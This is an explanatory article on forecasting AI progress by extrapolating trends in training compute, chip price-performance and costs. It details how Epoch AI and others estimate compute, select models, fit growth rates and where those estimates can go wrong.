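# Forecasting AI from long-run trends in compute, cost and economic output

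## What trend-based AI forecasting is and who does it

Trend-based AI forecasting extends a measured trend to estimate how advanced artificial intelligence will be in a given year, or when it will reach a given level. Forecasters choose a quantity they can measure over many years, such as the computing power used to train AI models ("compute"), the price of chips or the output of the world economy. They plot it against time on a logarithmic scale, fit a straight line and extend it. The extended line gives either a level for a given year, such as the compute of the largest training run, or the year in which the line crosses a level that the forecaster associates with some ability.

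Expert surveys don't use trend data, but ask AI researchers when they expect AI to have a given ability. Another approach is to start from how current systems work, list what they still lack and guess how long it will take to close the gaps. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) calls this path-specific forecasting.

Forecasters favour compute because it is the easiest quantity to count. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* attributed progress in AI to better algorithms, more data and more compute. It argued that algorithms and data are hard to track over time, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". OpenAI chose to measure the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the size of the biggest data centre, because it considered that number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

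There is some reason to trust trend extrapolation over expert opinion. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the field for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cited a 2012 study by Mullins, the most exhaustive review of old technology forecasts he had seen, as suggesting that quantitative trend analysis typically beats expert judgement. In a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he had already pointed to Philip Tetlock's finding that simple extrapolation is hard to beat in political prediction. Both results are evidence that measured trends tend to continue, but they don't establish whether anyone can infer an AI ability from such a trend. Muehlhauser put very little weight on hardware trends for that purpose.

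### Who publishes the trends

AI Impacts, Our World in Data and Epoch AI supply or publicise most of the data series used in trend-based AI forecasts.

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry. Grace is still its lead researcher, and the project is now based at MIRI. AI Impacts publishes pages on single questions or bodies of evidence and intends to keep revising them as people dispute them. For example, its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four earlier attempts to measure how much computing a dollar buys. AI Impacts found that two of the four drew on the same older dataset, compiled by the roboticist Hans Moravec, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It also spent about half an hour trying to substantiate a 2015 price in a Wikipedia table and failed; the price was less than a tenth of those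 it could find itself.

Other pages, such as AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), compare hardware with estimates of the brain's computing power. Grace reported in April 2020, in an update posted on AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines*, that the project had searched 37 technological trends for sudden jumps. Much of this material is now historical. AI Impacts last updated the cost-of-computing page in 2022 and the brain comparison in 2020, so neither is a reliable source for current growth rates.

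Our World in Data is an online publication that turns long-run statistics into free charts and essays. On its topic page *Artificial Intelligence*, it says it aims to widen a discussion that a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers now dominates. For its chart *Notable AI models*, it processes data from Epoch AI, separating compute figures that developers reported from those that Epoch estimated, and offers the result for download. Essays such as Max Roser's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) and Veronika Samborska's *Scaling up* (2025) explain the charts to newcomers. Because the data come from Epoch, an Our World in Data chart of training compute that agrees with an Epoch chart is not independent evidence.

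Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models, and became an organisation after their 2022 paper on compute trends did well, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Its public database, which its *AI scaling* describes as the largest of its kind, now covers over 3,700 models from 1950 onwards. Epoch fits growth rates to this and other data, and posts the current values on its *Trends in AI* dashboard.

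Many people rely on Epoch AI's numbers. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that the organisation is funded by philanthropic grants and paid work for clients that include Google and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and Epoch disclosed this funding only to contributors who asked, which Sevilla called a mistake. The lapse did not involve Epoch's compute estimates, which anyone can inspect entry by entry. But most compute charts in the field draw on that one database, so there are few independent checks on it.

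### Units and growth rates

Roser defines one FLOP, or floating-point operation, as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or computer. Older sources use FLOPS for the speed, which looks like the plural of FLOP, so it helps to check which one an author means.

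Multiplying a processor's speed by its running time gives the amount of computation it performs. Samborska gives the example of an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card, which would complete about 1.1 million petaFLOP in a year at full capacity. A petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP, so that is 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and dividing by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives a speed of roughly 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The most compute-intensive model in the data when she wrote had taken 50 billion petaFLOP, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP, to train, which would take the single card about 45,000 years.

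OpenAI's analysis used another unit of work, the petaflop/s-day, which is the amount of computation a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI counted 0.0054 petaflop/s-days for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. This is about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 470 petaFLOP, which matches Roser's figure.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. In Roser's chart of training compute, each grid line stands for 100 times the one below it. Training compute varies so widely that the chart needs such a scale. PaLM, a Google language model of 2022, took 2.5 billion petaFLOP, over five million times as much as AlexNet. On a linear chart one metre high, with PaLM at the top, AlexNet would be less than a thousandth of a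 millimetre above the bottom. On Roser's chart, the two are a little over three grid lines apart. The scale also makes large errors look small, since a threefold mistake in a model's compute moves its point by less than a quarter of the gap between two grid lines.

A logarithmic scale also straightens steady growth, and this is what lets a forecaster use a ruler. MathBench's *Why does log-transformation unbend the plot of exponential growth?*, a University of Maryland teaching page, starts with one bacterial cell. The population adds one cell, then two, then four, so an ordinary graph bends upward even though the multiplier never changes. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into repeated addition. If a quantity starts at C₀ and multiplies by g every year, then after t years

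C = C₀ × g^t, and so log₁₀ C = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g.

The second equation describes a straight line whose slope, log₁₀ g, is the number of orders of magnitude the quantity gains each year. Solving for t gives the waiting time until the quantity reaches a chosen target:

t = log₁₀(target / C₀) / log₁₀ g.

AI Impacts applied this formula to hardware performance per dollar, with an estimate for the human brain as the target.

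Publishers state the slope of a trend in several ways, which can be converted into one another. Epoch AI's dashboard lists the growth of training compute for frontier language models as 5× a year since 2020. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.699, so compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The doubling time is log 2 / log 5, or 0.301 / 0.699 = 0.431 years, which is 5.2 months. A tenfold rise takes 1 / 0.699 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Epoch AI also estimates that compute has risen around 10,000-fold in total since 2020. This is consistent with the annual rate, since a rise of four orders of magnitude would take 5.7 years at 5× a year.

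The same arithmetic gives the other rows here:

| Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× (49%) | 0.17 | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.78× (78%) | 0.25 | 1.2 years | 4 years |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |
| 10× | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 1 year |

AI Impacts usually gives trends in years per order of magnitude, Our World in Data prefers doubling times, and Epoch lets users switch between formats. Rounding during conversion can introduce errors that compound over time. OpenAI described its trend both as a doubling every 3.4 months and as roughly a factor of 10 each year, but a 3.4-month doubling time works out to about 11.5× a year. Over five years, the two versions differ by a factor of two.

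### From a line to a date: four assumptions

Using a compute trend to predict when AI will gain some ability depends on four assumptions: the data are right, the trend will persist, compute drives capability, and the forecaster knows how much compute the ability requires. A forecast of compute alone, such as the size of the largest training run three years from now, depends only on the first two. It can therefore be right even when a forecast of AI abilities based on the same trend is wrong.

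When developers don't disclose their compute, Epoch has to estimate it. Epoch grades its entries by confidence, and for the least certain grade, the 90% range reproduced by Our World in Data extends a factor of about 31 in either direction. For a single model, that equals about two years of growth at 5× a year. Fitting a line through hundreds of models largely cancels independent errors, but not errors that the estimates share. If every estimate assumes that chips run more efficiently than they do, the whole line is too high, and if the error grows over the years, the slope is wrong too.

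Whether a trend will continue is harder to check, because the evidence lies in the future. OpenAI acknowledged of its own chart that past trends "are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue". Growth rates in this field have changed before. AI Impacts found that the computing power a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every four years over a quarter of a century, but only tenfold every 10 to 16 years in data from around 2011 to 2017. Extrapolating the older rate across those six years would have given an estimate roughly ten times too high. Growth can also speed up, as it did for training compute around 2010 in Roser's chart. In his essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser listed events that could speed up or slow down AI progress, among them an end to Moore's law (the decades-long doubling of transistors per chip), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, and a "Sputnik moment" that sets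 off a race between governments.

There is good evidence that AI capability depends on both compute and software. OpenAI observed that within many domains more compute leads predictably to better performance, and Samborska attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to scale. Better software can also achieve the same performance with less compute. IBM's Deep Blue played chess at the world champion's level in 1997 with about 1.5 trillion instructions per second; by Muehlhauser's account, a program called Deep Junior did so in 2003 with a hundredth of that. A forecaster who tracks only compute will therefore miss progress that comes from software.

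Critics object most strongly to the choice of target level. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that a trend that has been steady for years will often hold for another year or two, but says nobody knows which level of the trend corresponds to which ability. For example, perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, can fall smoothly, but people have to build the model to find out how well it plays chess at a given value. Muehlhauser had set a similar test in 2013. He held that a useful measure must progress predictably enough to extrapolate, and that some level of it must robustly imply that AI has arrived. He knew of no measure that met both conditions.

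Part of the difficulty is deciding which ability to forecast. In 2015 Muehlhauser proposed defining high-level machine intelligence as a machine that matches the median worker in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He added that someone who cares about jobs might prefer 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and a cost no higher than the worker's. Many forecasters have used the human brain as a yardstick instead, but the estimates of its computing power that Muehlhauser had seen differed by many orders of magnitude.

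The faster the growth, the less an error in the target changes the forecast date, as long as the growth lasts. At 5× a year, a tenfold error moves the date by 17 months, and a thousandfold error moves it by little more than four years. At the slow pace of hardware progress that AI Impacts measured in the 2010s, a tenfold error moves it by 10 to 16 years.

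## Collecting the data: how much compute a model used

The accuracy of a compute trend depends on the figures for individual models, which developers often don't publish. Epoch AI's database contains 3,731 models, of which 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute, according to *Records*, a guide to the database's fields. Epoch estimates unreported compute either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used and how long training took. OpenAI used the same two methods in its 2018 analysis.

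### Counting operations

A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its tokens are the word fragments it reads. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works back through the network to find out how each parameter should change. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, this backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, because each layer needs two calculations: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

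training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

If the developer runs through the data more than once, the tokens count again each time.

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who built the model, used a more exact 174.6 billion parameters in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and got 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. They also gave the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. At 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP each, that equals 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, but both figures come from the same count of operations, so their agreement confirms only the unit conversion.

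The formula ignores the attention operation, through which a model relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues put this at typically less than 10% of the total for the models they analysed. The formula also assumes that every parameter works on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some parts of the network, and only the parameters in those parts should count. The formula also counts parameters that store word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, although they do almost no arithmetic. This matters for small models. The original Transformer of 2017 had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch calculated the total layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18.

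Layer-by-layer counts can also go wrong, and an error in one layer can greatly change the total. A worked example in Epoch's guide, for an imaginary model that reads sequences of images, puts the first layer at about 10^12 FLOP per image, but the formula in the guide's own table gives 1.6 × 10^8. This error makes the example's total about 700 times too high. No database entry depends on the example.

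### Counting chip time

When the size of the model or its data is unknown, the hardware may still give an answer:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. For Image GPT, an image-generating model, OpenAI reported only that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one NVIDIA V100 chip for 2,500 days. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Epoch assumed that OpenAI used this format and achieved 30% utilisation. With the time in seconds, the estimate is

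2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Both assumptions affect the estimate. Chips run much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and papers often omit which format they used. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch found that the estimate could differ fourfold depending on the format. Utilisation varies less, but hardly anyone reports it, and the database has a value for only 63 models. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Epoch's earlier guide lists published figures that include 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. If forecasters keep assuming the same value while utilisation improves, they will underestimate how fast compute grew.

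For this reason Epoch prefers to count operations whenever it has enough detail. The best check is to use both methods. Meta published the parameters, tokens and chip-hours for its 2023 model Llama 2-70B. Counting operations gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Estimating from the model's 1,720,320 hours on NVIDIA A100 chips, with a peak speed of 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed 40% utilisation, gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates would agree exactly at a utilisation of 43.5%, well within the normal range. Epoch ran the same comparison on a few other models, and the methods never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

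### AlphaStar: one model, three estimates

That agreement depends on clear documentation. Without it, estimates can differ widely, as they did for AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained a "league" of competing agents on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) estimated that AlphaStar used about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. One commenter pointed to an earlier calculation that was twelve times higher, and another replied that the right figure was less than a third of the post's estimate.

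| | Earlier calculation | Forum post | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 600 | 12 | 12 |
| Training days per agent | 14 | 44 | 44 |
| TPUs per agent | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Utilisation | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Speed per TPU (10^12 FLOP/s) | 420 | 420 | about 125 |
| Total (FLOP) | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 |

The totals imply the speeds in the first and last columns, assuming the correction left the post's other inputs unchanged.

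The two estimates differed most in the number of agents. DeepMind's announcement said that the league ran for 14 days, "using 16 TPUs for each agent". The earlier calculation took this to mean that 600 agents each trained for the full 14 days. The post treated the agents as trained in turn, with older ones kept as fixed opponents, and took 12 agents and 44 days from DeepMind's later paper in *Nature*. Going from 600 agents to 12 cuts the total by a factor of 50, while the longer training and extra TPUs raise it about sixfold. But the *Nature* paper described a later experiment with an upgraded algorithm, so the two estimates were for different training runs.

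The last correction concerned the word "TPU". The post had treated 420 × 10^12 FLOP/s as the speed of a single chip, but it is the speed of a board with several chips.

Estimates of the compute AlphaStar used range from 6 × 10^22 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 40. At 5× growth a year, that gap equals 2.3 years of growth in compute. The choice of estimate also affected the argument of the post, which claimed that OpenAI's compute trend had ended in 2018. AlphaStar would have been roughly on the trend line at the highest estimate, but the lowest is about a fifth of GPT-3's compute and supports the claim of a slowdown.

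### Which models to include

No database covers every model, so each series also depends on a rule about which ones to plot. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets any one of the criteria in *Inclusion*: more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance on a recognised test, historical significance, or a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Staff can also add models of similar importance. The database's main page sets the citation threshold at 1,000, so it helps to check which version a chart used.

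Epoch counts 1,128 models as notable. A trend line fitted to them describes the compute used in influential AI work, much of it done at universities on small budgets. The criteria for notability can also affect the slope of the line. The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model, and new models haven't had time to be cited 5,000 times. Recent models are therefore more likely to qualify through cost, users or test scores, which favours large companies. The data include only 215 models from before 2010, chosen mostly from textbooks and reviews.

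The notable set gives a poor estimate of how many models exist. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds, notes that its data leave out many models well below the frontier. Its counts for the lower thresholds are therefore likely to be too low, by an amount the authors found hard to estimate.

A top-*n* rule keeps only models that were among the *n* largest by compute when they came out. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used the top ten, which reduced 276 models to 41. This rule follows the leading group of developers and leaves out influential research that used little compute. A model stays in the set even after larger ones appear, because it is compared only with models that existed at its release. The choice of *n* varies, even within Epoch. Its main page defines frontier models as the top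 ten, while its *Records* page uses the top five, which leaves 138 models, so two charts of "frontier" compute may cover different models.

A running maximum is stricter still, because it includes a model only if it used more compute than every earlier one. It shows the largest known training run up to each date. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the paper for which researchers first built Epoch's database, found 26 such records between 1952 and 2022 after excluding two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With so few points, one or two models can change the result. Including the two programs gave seven records for 2016–2022 and a doubling time of 8.5 months. Excluding them gave nine records, because smaller, later models then counted, and shortened the doubling time to 7.5 months.

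Overestimates can also distort a running maximum, since a single inflated figure can exclude every later true record below it. If AlphaStar had entered such a series in 2019 at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, GPT-3 would not have appeared in it.

### Models whose developers don't disclose compute

Epoch's three confidence grades stand for these 90% ranges:

| Grade | Error in either direction | Typical basis |
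|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | The developer reported the figure, or every input to the calculation |
| Likely | 10× | An important detail, such as the number format, is missing |
| Speculative | 31× | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware or training time |

The grade refers to the least certain of three values: compute, parameters and the size of the dataset. Compute is usually the least certain.

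Epoch's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative entry, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about OpenAI's hardware and training time. Epoch's central estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Taken literally, the grade means the true figure could be anywhere from about twice GPT-3's compute to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

For many other closed models, Epoch knows neither the model's size nor its hardware, so it infers compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models tend to score higher with the same compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

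Epoch tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. These error figures apply only to models with known compute. If a developer had better methods than its open rivals, its model would score higher for the same compute, and the curve would overestimate the size of its training run.

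GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, allows a rough check of benchmark-based compute estimates against hardware. Epoch AI's list of large models gives it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on test scores. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and wrote that it had better evidence for these numbers than for the FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation the chip-time formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, two to nine times the figure from test scores. The hardware numbers are also estimates, based partly on satellite images of a data centre in Arizona, but the gap suggests that benchmark-based figures can be very inaccurate for the largest closed models.

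Compute figures inferred from test scores can't serve as evidence that more compute raises test scores, because the method assumes that it does. Epoch advises removing these figures from any such analysis, and the database has a field for filtering them out.

The method also fails for reasoning models, which spend extra computation on each answer, because a high score may reflect that computation rather than a larger training run. Epoch lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, but gives no compute estimate for eight of them: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, and three video generators. It included these eight because of their performance and their developers' resources. Epoch couldn't tell whether another 22 models belong on the list.

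That list ends in mid-2025, so it has no estimates for 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI's undated overview of its work gives the largest known training run as Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released that model in 2025. The full database is more current, and Epoch AI was still updating it in November 2026, but anyone plotting a 2026 model from it should first check the entry's grade and estimation method.

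A chart can extend into 2026 without including estimates for 2026 models. Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, based on Epoch's data, runs to August 2026, but it plots a running maximum, which repeats the last record until a new model beats it. A value for August therefore doesn't show that anyone has estimated the compute of a model from that month.

### Training compute is not total compute

Even an accurate figure for training compute covers only the run that produced the released model. Epoch's guide recommends counting the main training and any later fine-tuning, but not the trial versions researchers train along the way. Its reasons are that the final version matters most to anyone trying to reproduce the result, and that developers seldom report the rest.

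Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models for users. The estimate relies on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion for training and about $2 billion for research. OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over several years, and Epoch assumed two years.

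Final training runs account for a small part of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. GPT-4.5's was probably the most expensive. Epoch's ranges for its chips and training time imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion at rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, so even the top of the range is less than a quarter of the R&D total. Epoch concluded that most of the R&D compute went to research and experiments. The spending figures include projections for the last quarter of the year, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, but neither problem looks large enough to reverse that conclusion.

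Like OpenAI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai devoted only a minority of their R&D compute spending to final runs, according to Epoch AI's analysis of figures they disclosed when preparing to sell shares to the public. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says that the large companies use much of their compute to find out which training recipes work best. The same article notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals. One suspected reason is that xAI lacked improvements that other companies had found through experiments.

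If final runs always took the same share of a company's compute, leaving out the experiments would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But if companies shift compute from final runs to experiments, the compute used in final runs will grow more slowly than their total compute, and a forecaster could mistake the shift for a slowdown in AI investment. The evidence covers only three companies, and only one year at OpenAI, which is too little to show whether the share is changing.

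Total computing capacity is an alternative measure that is in some ways easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That range is far narrower than the one for a typical closed model, partly because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computers use. However, the year-end values go back only to 2023. They also measure the computers available rather than the work they did, and roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference.

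## Fitting growth rates to compute, chip prices and training costs

Once forecasters have a set of dated figures, they usually estimate the growth rate with log-linear regression. They take the base-10 logarithm of each figure and fit a straight line:

log₁₀ y = a + b × t.

The fitted line is log₁₀ y = a + bt, where y is the quantity, such as training compute, and t is the date in years. The slope b is the yearly gain in orders of magnitude, so y grows by a factor of 10^b each year. The intercept a sets the height of the line. Least squares, the usual method, finds the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Because these distances are in logarithms, a model that used ten times the predicted compute counts as much as one that used a tenth of it.

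Least squares gives this slope:

b = Σ (t − mean t) × (log₁₀ y − mean log₁₀ y) / Σ (t − mean t)².

Points far from the average date have the most influence on b, so the start date matters. For AlexNet (September 2012, 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP), GPT-3 (May 2020, 3.14 × 10^23) and GPT-4 (March 2023, 2.1 × 10^25), the formula gives b = 0.74, or growth of about 5.5× a year. Without AlexNet, b falls to 0.65, or 4.5× a year. Real datasets contain far more models, but an early cluster of small ones can steepen the line in the same way.

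Researchers often measure the uncertainty of the slope b with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample from their data, in which some models appear more than once and others not at all, refit the line, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the slopes gives a confidence interval. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the data. This range is narrower than the threefold error that Epoch now allows even for its most reliable grade of estimate.

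A bootstrap of this kind also treats each model as independent evidence, although models from the same year often share hardware and methods. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) similarly point out in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* that several decades of yearly data are statistically a small sample, because each observation is closely tied to the one before. Published intervals for growth rates are therefore probably too narrow.

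### Training compute and the break around 2010

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 models from 1952 to 2022, removed a few that used unusually little compute for their time, and fitted separate lines to three groups. The growth factors here follow from their doubling times.

| Group | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1952–2010 | 19 | 1.5× | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months |
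| Regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 4.3× | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Large-scale models, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 2.3× | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

The paper's abstract gives the first doubling time as roughly 20 months, but its conclusion gives 18 months, so people sometimes cite different numbers from it.

The argument for a break around 2010 rests mainly on the difference in slope. With all models included, compute doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and 2022, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months, far below the interval for the earlier period. Over twelve years, the earlier rate of doubling every 21.3 months multiplies compute by about 110, while the later rate multiplies it by about 55 million, a gap too large for errors in individual estimates to explain.

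The date of the break is much less certain. The data contain no sudden jump, and moving the break from 2010 to 2012 barely changes the results, giving doubling times of 19.6 months before the break and 5.7 months after it. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 because of the history of the field, although many accounts start the deep learning era with AlexNet in 2012. By 2010, researchers were already training large models on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips now used to train most AI models), and deep networks were beating older methods at recognising handwritten digits. Speech recognition groups also turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

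Growth may also have accelerated gradually. Epoch AI raised this possibility in its 2024 update of the compute trend but left it for later work. With only 19 models covering the first 58 years, it is hard to distinguish a sharp bend from a gentle curve. If growth is still accelerating, a straight line fitted to recent years will underestimate future compute.

Our World in Data, using Epoch's data, reports the same finding in rounder numbers, with compute doubling about every two years before 2010 and about every six months since.

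The separate trend for large-scale models has weaker support. The researchers picked out these models by eye on the chart, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Lowering the threshold added more models to the group and lengthened its doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The change is small, but the researchers said they weren't confident that the two groups were distinct.

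The fitted growth rate also depends on the end date. Compute in this dataset doubled every 3.7 months between September 2012 and December 2017, close to the 3.4 months OpenAI had reported for a similar period. Extending the series to February 2022 lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months.

### From 3.3× to 9.5× a year with one database

By 2024, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It used these estimates to fit lines to several groups of models. The last row of this table shows the current figure from Epoch AI's dashboard.

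| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Top ten by compute | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Top ten, without two AlphaGo models | After a 2018 slowdown | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Top ten, with the AlphaGo models | After a 2018 slowdown | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
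| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Top five language models | 2020 to November 2026 | 5× | 4–6× |

Over five years, growth of 9.5× a year produces about 200 times as much compute as growth of 3.3×. Most of the difference between these rates comes from language models and two AlphaGo models. Compute for language models grew fastest because they started far below the largest AI systems and caught up around 2020. It then grew at about 5× a year. The two AlphaGo models used exceptional amounts of compute in 2017, mostly to simulate games, so they steepen a trend line fitted to the years up to their release and flatten one fitted to the years from then on.

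The estimated growth rate also depends on how a frontier model is defined. On the data to May 2024, the threshold from the 2022 paper gives 3.7× a year, while the top-ten rule gives 5.3×. The size of the top group matters little, since any choice from the top five to the top twenty gives between 5.15× and 5.44×. When Epoch AI broke the growth of frontier compute down into its causes, it similarly found that the slope barely changed between the top five, ten and fifteen models, or between start years from 2017 to 2019.

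Very small groups are unreliable. OpenAI's five flagship GPT models give a rate of 10.9× a year, with an interval from 4.0× to 62.6×.

To test whether growth had slowed around 2018, Epoch AI compared a single straight line with a line that bends once. A bent line always fits at least as well because it has more parameters, so Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. For the top ten without the AlphaGo models, the straight line scored 222.4 and the bent line 201.5, and the bent line scored better in every bootstrap sample. The best date for the bend ranged from October 2016 to August 2019. For notable models as a whole, the straight line scored slightly better.

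Epoch also fitted each line to nine tenths of the data and used it to predict the rest. For the top ten, a line with a bend describes past data better than a straight line, but it reduced the average squared error of these predictions only from 0.53 to 0.51. Epoch advised summarising recent growth as 4–5× a year.

Epoch checked its growth rates by projecting training compute forward from GPT-3. At 4× a year, the largest model in March 2023 would have used about 10^25 FLOP, and at 5×, about 3 × 10^25. GPT-4 was released that month, and its training compute falls between the two projections. But the data used to estimate those rates included GPT-4. With only the data available in June 2020, the estimated rate would have been 3.2× a year for notable models or 6.9× for frontier models, and the two projections for GPT-4's release would have differed by a factor of about nine.

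Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows training compute currently growing 5× a year, which matches the 2024 estimate for top language models. A separate Epoch AI overview gives the interval as 4× to 6×. The largest training run in that overview is Grok 4, released in July 2025. It used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which works out to growth of 4.2× a year.

### How fast computing gets cheaper

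Price-performance is computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar. Estimates of its growth differ even more than estimates of compute growth, partly because researchers have measured different machines in different ways.

| Source | What it measures | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, since the 1940s | Instructions per second per dollar | 1.5 years | 5 years |
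| AI Impacts, since the 1940s | FLOP/s per dollar | 2.3 years | 7.7 years |
| AI Impacts, quarter-century to 2015 | Either measure | 1.2 years | 4 years |
| AI Impacts, 2011–2017 | Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | 3.0–4.8 years | 10–16 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Top GPUs at each date | 2.95 years | 9.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | GPUs used in machine learning | 2.07 years | 6.9 years |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | The average dollar spent on AI chips | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |

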